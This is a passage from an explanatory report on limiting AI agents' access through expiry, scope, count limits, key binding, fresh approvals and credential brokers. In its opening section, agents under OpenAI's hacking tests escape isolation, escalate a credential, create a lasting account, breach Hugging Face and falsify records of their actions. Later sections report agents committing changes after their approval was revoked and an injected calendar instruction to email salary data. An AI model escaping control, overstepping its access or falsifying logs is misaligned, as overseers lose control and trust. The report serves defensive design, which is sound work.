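Both problems appeared in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents that it was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had given the agents a shared credential for fetching software packages. In late June, agents used a software flaw to turn that credential into administrator access, and one of them created a lasting account. OpenAI discovered the account on 5 July, took the package system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Within days, after testing resumed, other agents got out through a different flaw. They found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset,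 and used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to reach credentials for its live servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents could also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

The agents thus relied heavily on credentials that OpenAI had never granted them. A time limit on the package credential would not have affected those credentials, but an expiry date on the exposed Hugging Face credentials might have made them useless before the agents found them. The intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI began revoking affected credentials only on 19 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day about the credentials it had found there, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

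This account of the credentials comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR but did not check OpenAI's report, and their remit did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They found that about 1,200 agents used the package system to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Sending those messages required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so access that OpenAI had intended to grant also contributed to the incident.

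Before treating a window as closed, the developer, or a program acting for the developer, should:

- compare the current accounts, keys, permissions and scheduled jobs with a list made before the window opened, and remove any that the task didn't require
- find out which stored credentials the agent could read, and replace any that it may have copied
- use records that the agent could not alter

The third check matters because some agents in the OpenAI tests looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

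### When the approval is out of date

An agent typically reads an approval, prepares a request and sends it some time later. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what can go wrong in that gap. In the paper's opening example, an agent prepares to deploy a piece of software, and the owner then revokes the only approval. The software, its destination and its specification haven't changed, so a service that checks only whether they are still the same version deploys the software without permission.

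A tool can check that its access is still valid, but its change may not take effect until after that access has expired. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. For example, a tool might check the clock at 14:29, while the window is open, and the database might apply the change at 14:31, after it has closed.

The approval can also go out of date while the window is open. Suppose the developer approves a migration script at 14:00, a colleague edits it at 14:12 and the agent runs it at 14:15. The agent is still within its half-hour window, but nobody has approved the edited version. A shorter window leaves less time for such an edit but can't detect one.

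Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorisation. To commit a change is to make it lasting, for example by writing it to the database. Under the rule, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact change at the moment when the service commits it. A justification can have five parts:

- an approval for this change that nobody has revoked
- the facts on which the approval depended, such as the version of the script, which must still be true
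- any earlier steps that had to finish first, which must be complete
- a match between the approved request and the one that the service is about to carry out
- a path that is still open, so that an agent can't commit work from a branch of the job that somebody has cancelled

The approval and the match are compulsory. Whoever writes the policy for a service decides which of the others it needs.

The service must check the justification and make the change in one indivisible step. Checking just before the change shortens the gap between the two, but the owner can still revoke the approval during that gap. In one set of tests, Santos-Grueiro had a program reread the approval before sending each change. The program caught withdrawals made before the reread but missed those made after it.

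*AID-Guard* (2026), a separate design, also rechecks authority at each stage from the first request to the final action, even when earlier checks have succeeded.

### Two approvals for one ticket

Checking every item on the list is not enough if the items come from different approvals. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that tries to change the status of a ticket, a record of a task or problem. An approver gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, making it version 8. An approver gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes that approval, but nobody revokes approval 3.

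| | Is the approval live? | Does it match version 8? | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 | Refuse |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Parts of both | Yes, using approval 3 | Yes, using approval 4 | Refuse, but an item-by-item check allows it |

An item-by-item check finds a live approval, approval 3, and evidence that matches the current version of the ticket, from approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, so checking signatures wouldn't reveal the problem. But approval 3 doesn't cover the current version, and approval 4, which did, is no longer in force.

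The error lies in the order of the logic. If *J* stands for a justification and *s* for an item that the policy requires, the faulty check asks whether

for every *s*, there is some *J* in which *s* is valid.

The correct check asks whether

there is some *J* in which every *s* is valid.

To enforce this, each service signs its evidence together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to. Evidence with different identifiers can't be combined. But the rule doesn't require every approval to be current. If nobody had revoked approval 4, it would be enough by itself, even though approval 3 is outdated.

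Santos-Grueiro found this particular mistake only in test cases built to produce it. Simpler mismatches between approvals and actions have occurred in real products.

### Approval failures in real products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws that vendors have since fixed in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product did. OpenClaw, for example, could show the user a command without some of its arguments, the details that tell it what to act on, and then run the full command. An expiry date would not have helped in these cases, because the action went beyond the approval from the start.

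In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a relevant change. OpenClaw could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it, or carry out a queued action after the operator had tightened the rules. A time limit might have prevented some of these failures if it had expired before the action ran.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw. They show that such failures occur in deployed products, but Santos-Grueiro doesn't use them to estimate how often.

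### Whether agents notice a change

An agent could in principle check again whether an approval still holds before acting on it. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 synthetic tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner revoked the approval or changed something it depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool to look up the current status.

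The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change on a service that didn't enforce the rule. The totals for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked some requests.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
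| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The first column makes the models look worse than they are, because in most of those runs the agent had no way to discover the change, so any completed task counted as unauthorised. But an agent that reread the records could see 14 of the 36 changes. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight of those 14 tasks without authority, Sonnet 5.5 completed nine and Gemma completed 13.

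Notices worked well when they arrived in time. Qwen failed 15 times despite a notice. Twelve of those failures occurred because it had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

Sometimes the agent never gets a chance to check. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause for human approval before running a tool. It shows the person information from the time of the model's request, which may be an hour old if the person takes an hour to answer. Once the person approves, it runs the tool without checking that information again. In 23 test runs, LangChain applied all 28 changes that had lost their authorization during the pause. Better instructions would have made no difference, because the model wasn't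 called between the owner's change and the action. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the system refused all 28.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In another LangChain test, each of the five models requested two changes to the same ticket in one message, and the approver approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change created version 8, so the second approval was out of date before the agent used it. LangChain applied the second change anyway.

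### Publishing after the owner has said no

A more realistic test used OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents. The agents had to fix old bugs in a widely used Python library, test the fixes and publish them to production (the live version). In some runs, the owner revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval, without telling the agent.

When the publishing service checked only that the files were consistent, it applied all 12 production changes that GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 submitted after approval had been revoked. With the commit-time check, it applied none. These results follow from the design, because a service that doesn't check approvals can't detect that one has been revoked. Qwen and Gemma seldom reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

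When the service refused the production change, the agents published to staging, the test version, in 11 of 12 runs. They had separate permission for staging, and their instructions named it as the fallback. In the other run, the agent stopped. No agent tried to force the production change through, though they might have been more likely to try if the task had no approved alternative.

The code passed its tests even in the unauthorised runs. The official scoring program for τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, also gave full marks to changes the agents made after the owner revoked permission. A developer who judges the agent by its finished work could easily miss that it acted without permission.

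### What the commit-time check costs, and where it stops

CommitGate, the program Santos-Grueiro wrote to select a valid justification, added 0.17–0.63 milliseconds to the admission step when requests came one at a time, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy with the same evidence. The whole process took roughly 47–57 milliseconds. A service that checks no approvals today would presumably slow down more if it adopted CommitGate.

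Strict checks also block more changes. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, the first change created a new version and the service rejected the other 15. In the LangChain tests, the policy tied approval to the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent hadn't read was enough to block the agent's change.

Timing is more difficult if one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, because neither can check the approval and write the data in one step. The approval service therefore issues a reservation, a single-use permission that covers one exact change and expires soon after issue. The data service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If the owner revokes the original approval before then, the reservation still works until it expires. With a lifetime of *τ*, and clocks that may each be wrong by *ε*, the data service can accept it for at most *τ*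 + 2*ε* after issue. The tests used lifetimes of between ten milliseconds and ten seconds, so the method itself relies on a very short access window.

The paper is a preprint, and its guarantee depends on several conditions. The policy must list every fact that matters. If it leaves out the script's version, an edited script will pass the check. The services that issue the evidence must not falsify it, and every protected change must go through the check. An agent that finds a database password and connects by another route avoids the check. The check also cannot retrieve data that the agent has already disclosed.

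The study of agents' behaviour ran each synthetic task once per condition. It is good evidence that capable current models act on outdated approvals, but a poor guide to how often they would do so in a company's own systems.

### Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

Many agent tools save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state that let it resume after a crash or a mistake. If a checkpoint includes permissions, restoring the agent may restore those too.

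*ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of a manager who approves one deletion with a single-use token. The agent deletes the data, and the system marks the token as used. If somebody then restores a checkpoint from before the deletion, the token may appear unused. In an experiment with Claude Code's checkpoint feature and the model Qwen3-32B, the agent repeated a completed action in all ten trials after a restore and never without one. The experiment was small, used only one model, and tested duplicate actions rather than revived tokens, but both problems arise because the restored agent has lost the record of what happened. *ACRFence* recommends that used credentials stay used after a restore, which requires keeping the record of their use outside the checkpoint.

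Restoring a checkpoint could also reopen an access window, depending on how the tool stores the deadline. If the checkpoint records that access ends at 14:30 on a certain day, the access will still have expired when somebody restores the checkpoint a week later. If it records that 20 minutes remain, the agent may get another 20 minutes.

*Matoi* (2026) covers a related case where the facts change and then change back. If somebody undoes an edit to a ticket, evidence about the earlier version may apply again, but a revoked approval should not come back. *Matoi* therefore gives the agent's authority a number that goes up with every change, including a reactivation. An approval with an old number remains invalid even if everything else looks the same as before, and restarting the agent doesn't create a new one.

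### Copies that share one permission

Restoring replaces an agent with an earlier version of itself. Forking creates two or more copies that can run at once. If each of two copies could take 1,000 rows a second from the customer table, together they would take all three million rows in 25 minutes, within a window that was too short for one agent.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that edit their own code and produce successors. In their example, an agent may spend up to 100 units and run in one place at a time. It creates two successors. A system that checks each successor separately approves both and gives each the original's permissions, so together they can spend 200 units and run in two places at once.

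Revocation can fail as well. If the owner revokes the original agent's permission while one of its successors is offline, that successor may later return with a saved copy of the old grant, or pass the copy to a successor of its own. Replacing an agent also has to happen in one step, because if the system activates the new version and crashes before disabling the old one, both can act.

Zhu and Wang propose a ledger that the agents can't alter, and a service that consults it before every protected action. Each version of an agent gets a new identity, even if its code is identical to an earlier one. When an agent forks, the ledger disables the original and activates its successors in the same step, and the successors divide whatever remains of its budget. At all times,

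amount already spent + amounts left to all active versions ≤ original grant.

If the agent has used 25 of its 100 units before forking, its two successors might receive 40 and 35 of the remaining 75. Restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't give back the 25 units.

The ledger also records every version's ancestors. When the owner revokes one version's authority, the service refuses any later action by a version descended from it. A copy that was offline doesn't need to receive notice of the revocation, because the service will refuse it when it next tries to act. The owner can authorize the software again, but only with a new grant from an independent source.

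*Agent libOS* (2026) uses a similar rule when it forks an agent from a checkpoint. It compares the saved permissions with the current ones and removes any that have expired, have been revoked, or allow only a limited number of uses.

Zhu and Wang tested their design on 32 prepared cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse, and it got all of them right. They also tested a simple rule that accepts an action as long as the session is live and the agent's own grant hasn't expired, which is roughly what an access window checks. That rule allowed all 32 cases, including the 18 it should have refused. Another rule, which judged each successor separately against a fixed ceiling, got 29 right but missed the duplicated budget.

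The authors chose both the cases and the simplified rules, so these scores don't show how existing products would perform. Their prototype also doesn't verify who is calling it, and a real deployment would have to. As with Santos-Grueiro's check, the protection covers only actions that pass through the service.

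## What has to be limited besides time?

In Zhu and Wang's example, the agent had a budget of 100 units, a limit that can't be expressed as a deadline. For the migration, the developer could restrict which data the agent may access, how many times it may connect and how many rows it may read. They could also tie the agent's token to a private key, or require a new approval before the agent deletes anything.

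### Scope

Suppose the developer gives the agent the database server's administrator password for 30 minutes. A hijacked agent could copy the payment records, and an agent that confused two names could delete the orders table. If the agent has access only to the customer table, it can do neither, however long the access lasts.

The developer might narrow the grant further, to changes in the table's structure. A hijacked agent then couldn't read or copy any customer records, but it could still delete the table, because deletion is also a change to its structure. Ordinary permissions in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can't enforce even this limit, because an account has to own a table to alter it, and an owner can restore its own permission to read the rows. One solution is to review the migration script in advance and store it in the database as a function that runs with the owner's permissions.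 The agent's account then needs permission only to run the function.

Many services offer only broad scopes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an OAuth scope such as `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient or the content. The review recommends also limiting the arguments of each call and how much of the result goes back to the model.

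An invented case illustrates the value of scope. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a sentence asking it to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction and requests the salary from the personnel system. Both this request and the attempt to send the email fail because the grant covers only the calendar, whether or not a filter recognises the sentence as malicious.

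The case is harder if the user has also asked the assistant to email the summary to someone outside the company. Sending email is then within scope, and a check at the email service can't distinguish the user's message from the attacker's. The system would need to track which text influenced the request. Some research prototypes do this, but Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent may gather to what its original task requires. An agent with permission to read a sensitive file and send email may be able to email the file's contents, even though each call passes its own check.

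### Count and amount

A count limit restricts how often the agent may use its access. Boundary can limit the number of connections, for example, but a single connection can carry thousands of commands. A single-use token for the stored migration function is stricter, because a second run fails. It can also expose a theft, because if a thief uses the token first, the agent's attempt fails and the developer has a reason to investigate. Neither limit helps against a command that does its harm the first time it runs.

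An amount limit caps a total, such as rows read or money spent. Suppose the agent needs 1,000 sample rows to check its work, and a gateway cuts it off at that number. If the agent is hijacked, it can take at most 1,000 rows, however fast it copies, instead of the 1.8 million it could take with only the 30-minute window.

The cap on rows read works because the agent can run the migration without reading many rows. But the database has to rewrite all three million rows, so a cap on changed rows would have to be at least that high and wouldn't protect the table from a faulty migration.

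A spending cap would have helped METR more than an expiry date. An attacker spending $28,600 a day would have reached a $5,000 cap in a little over four hours. The loss would have stopped there even if the attacker had stayed on the server and copied replacement keys, provided all the keys counted towards the same cap. But METR ran large evaluations of its own, so it might have needed a much higher cap.

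A cap on each payment is weaker than a cap on the total. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent may spend up to $1,500 on a flight and finds one for $847. If the payment service checks only the size of each charge, the agent could buy the ticket twice. Preventing that requires a running total shared by all the agent's copies, which the agent can't reset, as in Zhu and Wang's ledger.

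### Tokens that need a private key

Key binding makes a copied token useless without a matching private key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension to OAuth published in 2023, works as follows:

1. The tool generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The issuer ties the token to the public key, for example by including a hash of that key in the token.
3. For each request, the tool signs a short statement with the private key. The statement includes the address and type of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
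4. The service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token and that the statement fits the request.

Kerberos's authenticators served a similar purpose using a session key. A thief who copies only the token from a log at 14:10 can't use it, even though it doesn't expire for another 20 minutes.

The protection depends on where the tool keeps the private key. A thief who copies the file that `aws login` creates gets the key along with the refresh token. A security chip can prevent this by signing statements without releasing the key. Malware on the developer's machine may still get signatures from the chip, but it can't copy the key to another machine.

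Key binding doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own token. A hijacked agent's requests still carry a valid signature, and Surapani and colleagues note that proof of holding the key doesn't show that the model chose the action for an authorised purpose.

### Fresh approval for a named action

The developer can approve the window at 14:00 and still require a separate approval for certain actions, such as deleting a table. Routine commands run without interruption. If the agent tries to delete the customer table at 14:10, the tool pauses and shows the developer the command. Unlike the previous limits, this can stop a deletion that is within the agent's scope and takes a single request.

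The prompt has to give the developer enough information to know when to refuse. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" recreates the confused deputy problem, with the person as the deputy, because they can't see what authority they are lending. They propose that the prompt show the operation, its target and arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. If a bug report led to the deletion request, the developer would see that. They would reserve these prompts for actions such as payments, deletions, deployments, permission changes and messages to outsiders, since people who see too many start approving them mechanically.

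The approval should also still be valid, and cover the exact command, when the database commits the change.

The main weakness is that somebody has to list the dangerous actions in advance, and harmless-looking types of command can do as much damage. The migration has to update every row in the customer table. A command that blanks out every customer's name is also an update, so a rule that covers only deletions would allow it.

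### Permission for each action, and the first credential

A system can also issue permission separately for each action, and a program usually makes the decision. In the design Surapani and colleagues describe, the agent proposes a call, and the system checks who delegated the task, whether the operation and its arguments fit the grant, whether the timing is still valid and where the request came from. The system issues permission for that call only after these checks pass. Between calls, the agent holds no permission that a thief could use on the database.

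But the agent needs some credential to make its first request, or the system can't identify who is asking. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They propose giving the agent two kinds of credential. The first only identifies the running program. It might show that this is the agent run the developer started at 14:00, but the database wouldn't accept it. The second authorises one action, and the system issues it after checking the request.

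A thief who copies the first credential can still ask for permissions, so the arrangement is only as safe as the checks on each request. If the system approves any plausible call from a known agent, the first credential is almost as useful to the thief as the database password. Key binding would help because the first credential has to last for the whole run.

Many organisations would first have to give their agents identities of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. It also cautions that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. Per-action checks partly address this by examining each request, but they need a precise description of the task. Surapani and colleagues found no widely adopted vocabulary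 for expressing a task such as "split this column and touch nothing else" in a form that different services could enforce.

### How macaroons narrow a token

When an agent passes part of its job to another agent, the second one should get less access than the first. Asking the issuer for a new access token each time is slow, and the issuer may not offer one that is narrow enough. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a token that any holder can restrict without contacting the issuer.

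Macaroons rely on a message authentication code, a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Somebody without the key can't produce the right code for a new message or work out the key from a code they've seen. Macaroons use a common type called HMAC and chain the codes, using each code as the key for the next.

Suppose a gateway in front of the database holds a secret key, *K*, and issues a macaroon to the developer's tool. The tool adds three restrictions, which the paper calls caveats, before handing the macaroon to the agent.

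| Who acts | What they add | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A random identifier, *n* | *s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, *n*) |
| Developer's tool | "database = customers" | *s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, "database = customers") |
| Developer's tool | "action = run migration" | *s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, "action = run migration") |
| Developer's tool | "time < 14:30" | *s*<sub>3</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>2</sub>, "time < 14:30") |

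The agent receives the identifier, the three restrictions in readable form and the last code, *s*<sub>3</sub>, but not the earlier codes. When the agent sends a request, the gateway recomputes the chain from *K* and checks that the result is *s*<sub>3</sub>. It then checks that the request meets each restriction.

If the agent deletes "time < 14:30" from the list, the gateway's chain will end at *s*<sub>2</sub>, so the agent would have to present *s*<sub>2</sub>. It can't calculate *s*<sub>2</sub> from *s*<sub>3</sub>, because *s*<sub>2</sub> was the key used to compute *s*<sub>3</sub>. Changing 14:30 to 18:00 fails for the same reason. The agent can add a restriction, because it needs only *s*<sub>3</sub> to compute the next code. For example, it could give a helper agent a macaroon that expires at 14:10. Adding "time < 18:00" wouldn't extend the agent's access, because every restriction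 must hold and the 14:30 limit remains.

In the paper's version of the check, the gateway treats any restriction it doesn't recognise as unmet and rejects the request. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The developer must still keep the original macaroon away from the agent, because an agent that finds *s*<sub>0</sub> in a file can ignore all three restrictions.

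A restriction can also require evidence from another service. For example, the developer's tool could require the company's approval service to confirm the migration. The tool creates a new key and includes two encrypted copies of it in the macaroon, one for the approval service and one for the gateway. If the approval service approves the migration, it uses the key to create a second macaroon, perhaps with a one-minute expiry. The agent presents both macaroons, and the gateway uses its copy of the key to verify the second. The gateway and the approval service don't need a direct connection. If the developer withdraws consent, the approval service stops issuing confirmations, and access ends when the last one expires.

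Macaroons are still bearer credentials, so a thief who copies one gets whatever access remains. Using a macaroon doesn't change it, so the gateway has to keep a record of uses to enforce a single-use limit. In the basic design, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because checking the chain requires *K*. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that older systems based on public-key certificates could express similar restrictions, and that the advantages of macaroons are efficiency and ease of adoption.

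Macaroons can also be added to OAuth. Madden (2024) describes OAuth tokens that carry expiry, scope and key binding as macaroon restrictions. If a token has several expiry times, the earliest applies. Madden lists the lack of a standard as one reason not to use macaroons. Developers can therefore use them only where the service, or a gateway in front of it, supports them.

### Infisical's broker for databases and servers

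A credential broker can enforce limits on services that accept only an ordinary password. Infisical, a company that makes software for managing secrets, offers one for agents. For the migration, the developer might type:

`infisical pam agentic access --account prod/customer-db --duration 30m -- claude`

The command opens a port, a local connection point, on the developer's machine and starts Claude Code in a sandbox, a restricted environment. The agent connects to the port as if the port were the database. As Infisical explains, the service then checks the developer's role, the duration and any approval the account requires, and opens a session. Its gateway adds the password before the connection reaches the database. The password never reaches the developer's machine, so neither the agent nor malware there can copy it.

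The agent can still do anything the database account allows, including deleting the customer table. The `--account` option only selects accounts, so the developer has to set any limit on commands in the database itself. Without that option, according to Infisical's *AI Agents*, the agent can reach every account the developer could open a session on. A single task usually needs fewer accounts than that.

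Infisical's *pam agentic access* specifies a time limit for each session, which is one hour by default. If the account doesn't require approval, the agent can presumably start another session after 30 minutes. If the account does require approval, the agent's first attempt fails and sends a request to a reviewer. Once somebody approves it, the agent's next attempt works. An agent can't approve a request, even when it runs under the login of a person who could.

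The sandbox is meant to stop the agent from reading the developer's Infisical login, which the agent could use to open more accounts. It leaves the `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh` folders readable so that ordinary development work can continue, and the agent keeps its network access. A hijacked agent could therefore send AWS credentials to an attacker. The sandbox also wouldn't necessarily have stopped PocketOS's agent from finding a token in an unrelated file. Infisical describes the sandbox as an extra layer of defence and says it can't guarantee that an agent won't find secrets on the machine.

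The broker also gives attackers new targets. The gateway can supply passwords for many databases, so taking it over could expose all of them, whereas a stolen configuration file might expose one. The developer's Infisical login also becomes more valuable to an attacker. The local port may be another way in, because the agent doesn't have to authenticate to use it. Unless Infisical checks which program is connecting, malware on the same machine could presumably reach the database through the port during the run. Infisical recommends running its separate proxy for web services on a different machine from the agent's.

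An agent that runs on a schedule needs its own identity, and Infisical can authenticate it with a client ID and secret. This raises the first-credential problem again, because the broker removes the database password from the machine, but the machine may now store a secret for the broker. Infisical's tool withholds that secret from the agent and can use a cloud server's identity instead, where one is available.

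To cut off an agent, an administrator usually has to remove its role and end any live sessions, because removing the role only prevents new sessions. For an account that requires approval, revoking the grant ends its sessions immediately.

### 1Password's broker for websites

1Password for Claude does a similar job for websites. A developer could use it to let Claude sign in to a hosting company's control panel and start the migration there. The 1Password app first pairs with Claude's desktop app and checks that it comes from Anthropic. Each agent session then gets its own cryptographic keys.

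When Claude needs to sign in, it describes the task and the website. 1Password shows the developer a prompt with the matching items already selected, and the developer can change the selection or refuse. If the developer approves, 1Password releases the selected items only to that agent session. Claude can see an item's title, username and web address, but never its password. Claude stops reading the page while the 1Password browser extension enters the password and submits the form. If the submission fails, the extension clears the password before Claude continues.

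This is much narrower than an approval in `op`. It comes close to what users on 1Password's forum had asked for, but it covers only website logins, so it wouldn't help a script that needs an API key. It also protects against one kind of hijacking. The extension fills a password only on a website saved with that item, so an attacker can't use a lookalike page to collect it.

1Password deletes the released items when the agent reports its task complete or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest. But the control panel separately sets how long a login lasts, so Claude might stay signed in after 1Password deletes the password. While signed in, Claude can do whatever the website allows. 1Password lists this among its accepted risks and leaves control of the agent's behaviour to the agent's maker.

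This setup gives attackers a new target, the software on the developer's Mac. 1Password says malware running under the developer's account could interfere with the protections. A compromised Claude app could also request passwords under a false pretext, although the developer would still have to approve each request.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026, combines several of these limits. It adapts passkeys for programs that can't touch a sensor. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the agent's private keys in secure hardware and signs requests on the agent's behalf. Each key works for only one service.

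The developer sets the limits in a mandate, a statement that names the agent's key and lists the services the agent may use and the actions it may take. The mandate also gives an expiry time and specifies which actions need fresh approval. Before the migration, the developer would read a plain-language version on a phone or computer and sign it with a passkey. The database service would store the agent's public key with the mandate.

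For a routine command, the database service sends a random challenge. The authenticator checks the mandate, then signs the challenge together with the requested action and a counter that rises each time. If the signature and the mandate are valid, the service issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP. The software that launched the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection, so a hijacked model can't obtain a signature for one website and use it on another.

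If the agent asks to delete the customer table, the authenticator sends a summary to the developer's phone. The developer's passkey signs a hash of that exact request, so the approval can't authorise a different deletion or the same one twice. The agent can run in a data centre far from the phone. If the agent delegates work to a helper, the helper's mandate can't include any service or action that the agent's mandate lacks, and it can't expire later than the agent's.

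Ganesan considers five real incidents and estimates that the design would have blocked three, including the Shai-Hulud worm, and contained the other two. The design has no full implementation, so nobody has measured its speed or security, or whether people would read the prompts carefully. The security analysis is also informal.

The estimate for the Nx theft seems optimistic because it assumes that developers' machines would have had no credentials on disk to steal. For that to be true, either the services developers use would have to support the new system or a broker would have to hold the old tokens. Developers would also have to delete any copies. The result for the GitHub demonstration is easier to accept, because a mandate limited to named repositories would have kept the agent out of the others.

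Ganesan acknowledges two further weaknesses. On most desktop systems, the hardware can't identify which program requested a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an attacker with administrator access can defeat. A hijacked agent can also still misuse any service and action that the mandate allows. For example, if the developer lists table updates as routine, the authenticator will sign an update that blanks every customer's name.

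### Which limits address which failures

The table assumes that the developer has set each limit correctly for the migration and that the agent can't bypass it.

| Limit | Stolen credential | Hijacked agent | Agent's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry at 14:30 | Prevents use after 14:30; does not affect earlier use | Reduces slow copying; does not affect a quick deletion | Reduces mistakes after the task; does not affect mistakes during it |
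| Scope: customer table only | Reduces harm to that table | Prevents harm to other data; does not affect harm to that table | Prevents harm to other data; does not affect harm to that table |
| Count: one use | Prevents use after the agent's; does not affect a thief who gets there first | Reduces repeated actions; does not affect a single one | Prevents an accidental second run; does not affect the first |
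| Amount: 1,000 rows read | Reduces copying to 1,000 rows; does not affect deletion | Reduces copying to 1,000 rows; does not affect deletion | Reduces accidental disclosure; does not affect deletion |
| Key binding | Prevents use of a copied token, unless the thief also has the private key | Does not affect | Does not affect |
| Fresh approval for deletion | Prevents deletion if the developer refuses; does not affect copying | Prevents deletion if the developer refuses; does not affect copying | Prevents deletion if the developer notices the mistake; does not affect a bad update |

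## How long should a window be, and who should open it?

The developer could have given the migration five minutes or a whole day instead of half an hour. A shorter window leaves less time for misuse but interrupts the work more often. If an agent needs access throughout an eight-hour day, five-minute windows require 96 approvals and 30-minute windows require 16. The extra approvals add protection only if the person reads each request before approving it.

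### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who see many permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they don't approve everything automatically.

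A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore made testers less likely to refuse the command, but most would have approved it even early in a session. The testers were working in a test environment, so developers who could damage their own projects might be more careful.

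Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for many users. In this mode, a classifier (a model that judges whether an action is dangerous) replaces most of the prompts. It blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. However, in an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes agents that attempted migrations on a production database, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

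Developers also admit to approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often did this for at least one type of action. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative.

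Some people turn the prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had approved actions automatically, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

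Reducing the number of prompts may not make people read the remaining ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Yet this group approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, while the group that saw every prompt approved 40%. The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, leaving most of the decisions for later. Yan treats the comparison of approval rates as exploratory, and the study put no real money or files at risk.

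Both experiments tested prompts for single actions, and neither varied the length of an access window. There is therefore little evidence that longer windows would lead to more careful approvals. If a developer always says yes, it is also risky for a tool to respond by lengthening the window. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

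### The dispute over frequent logins

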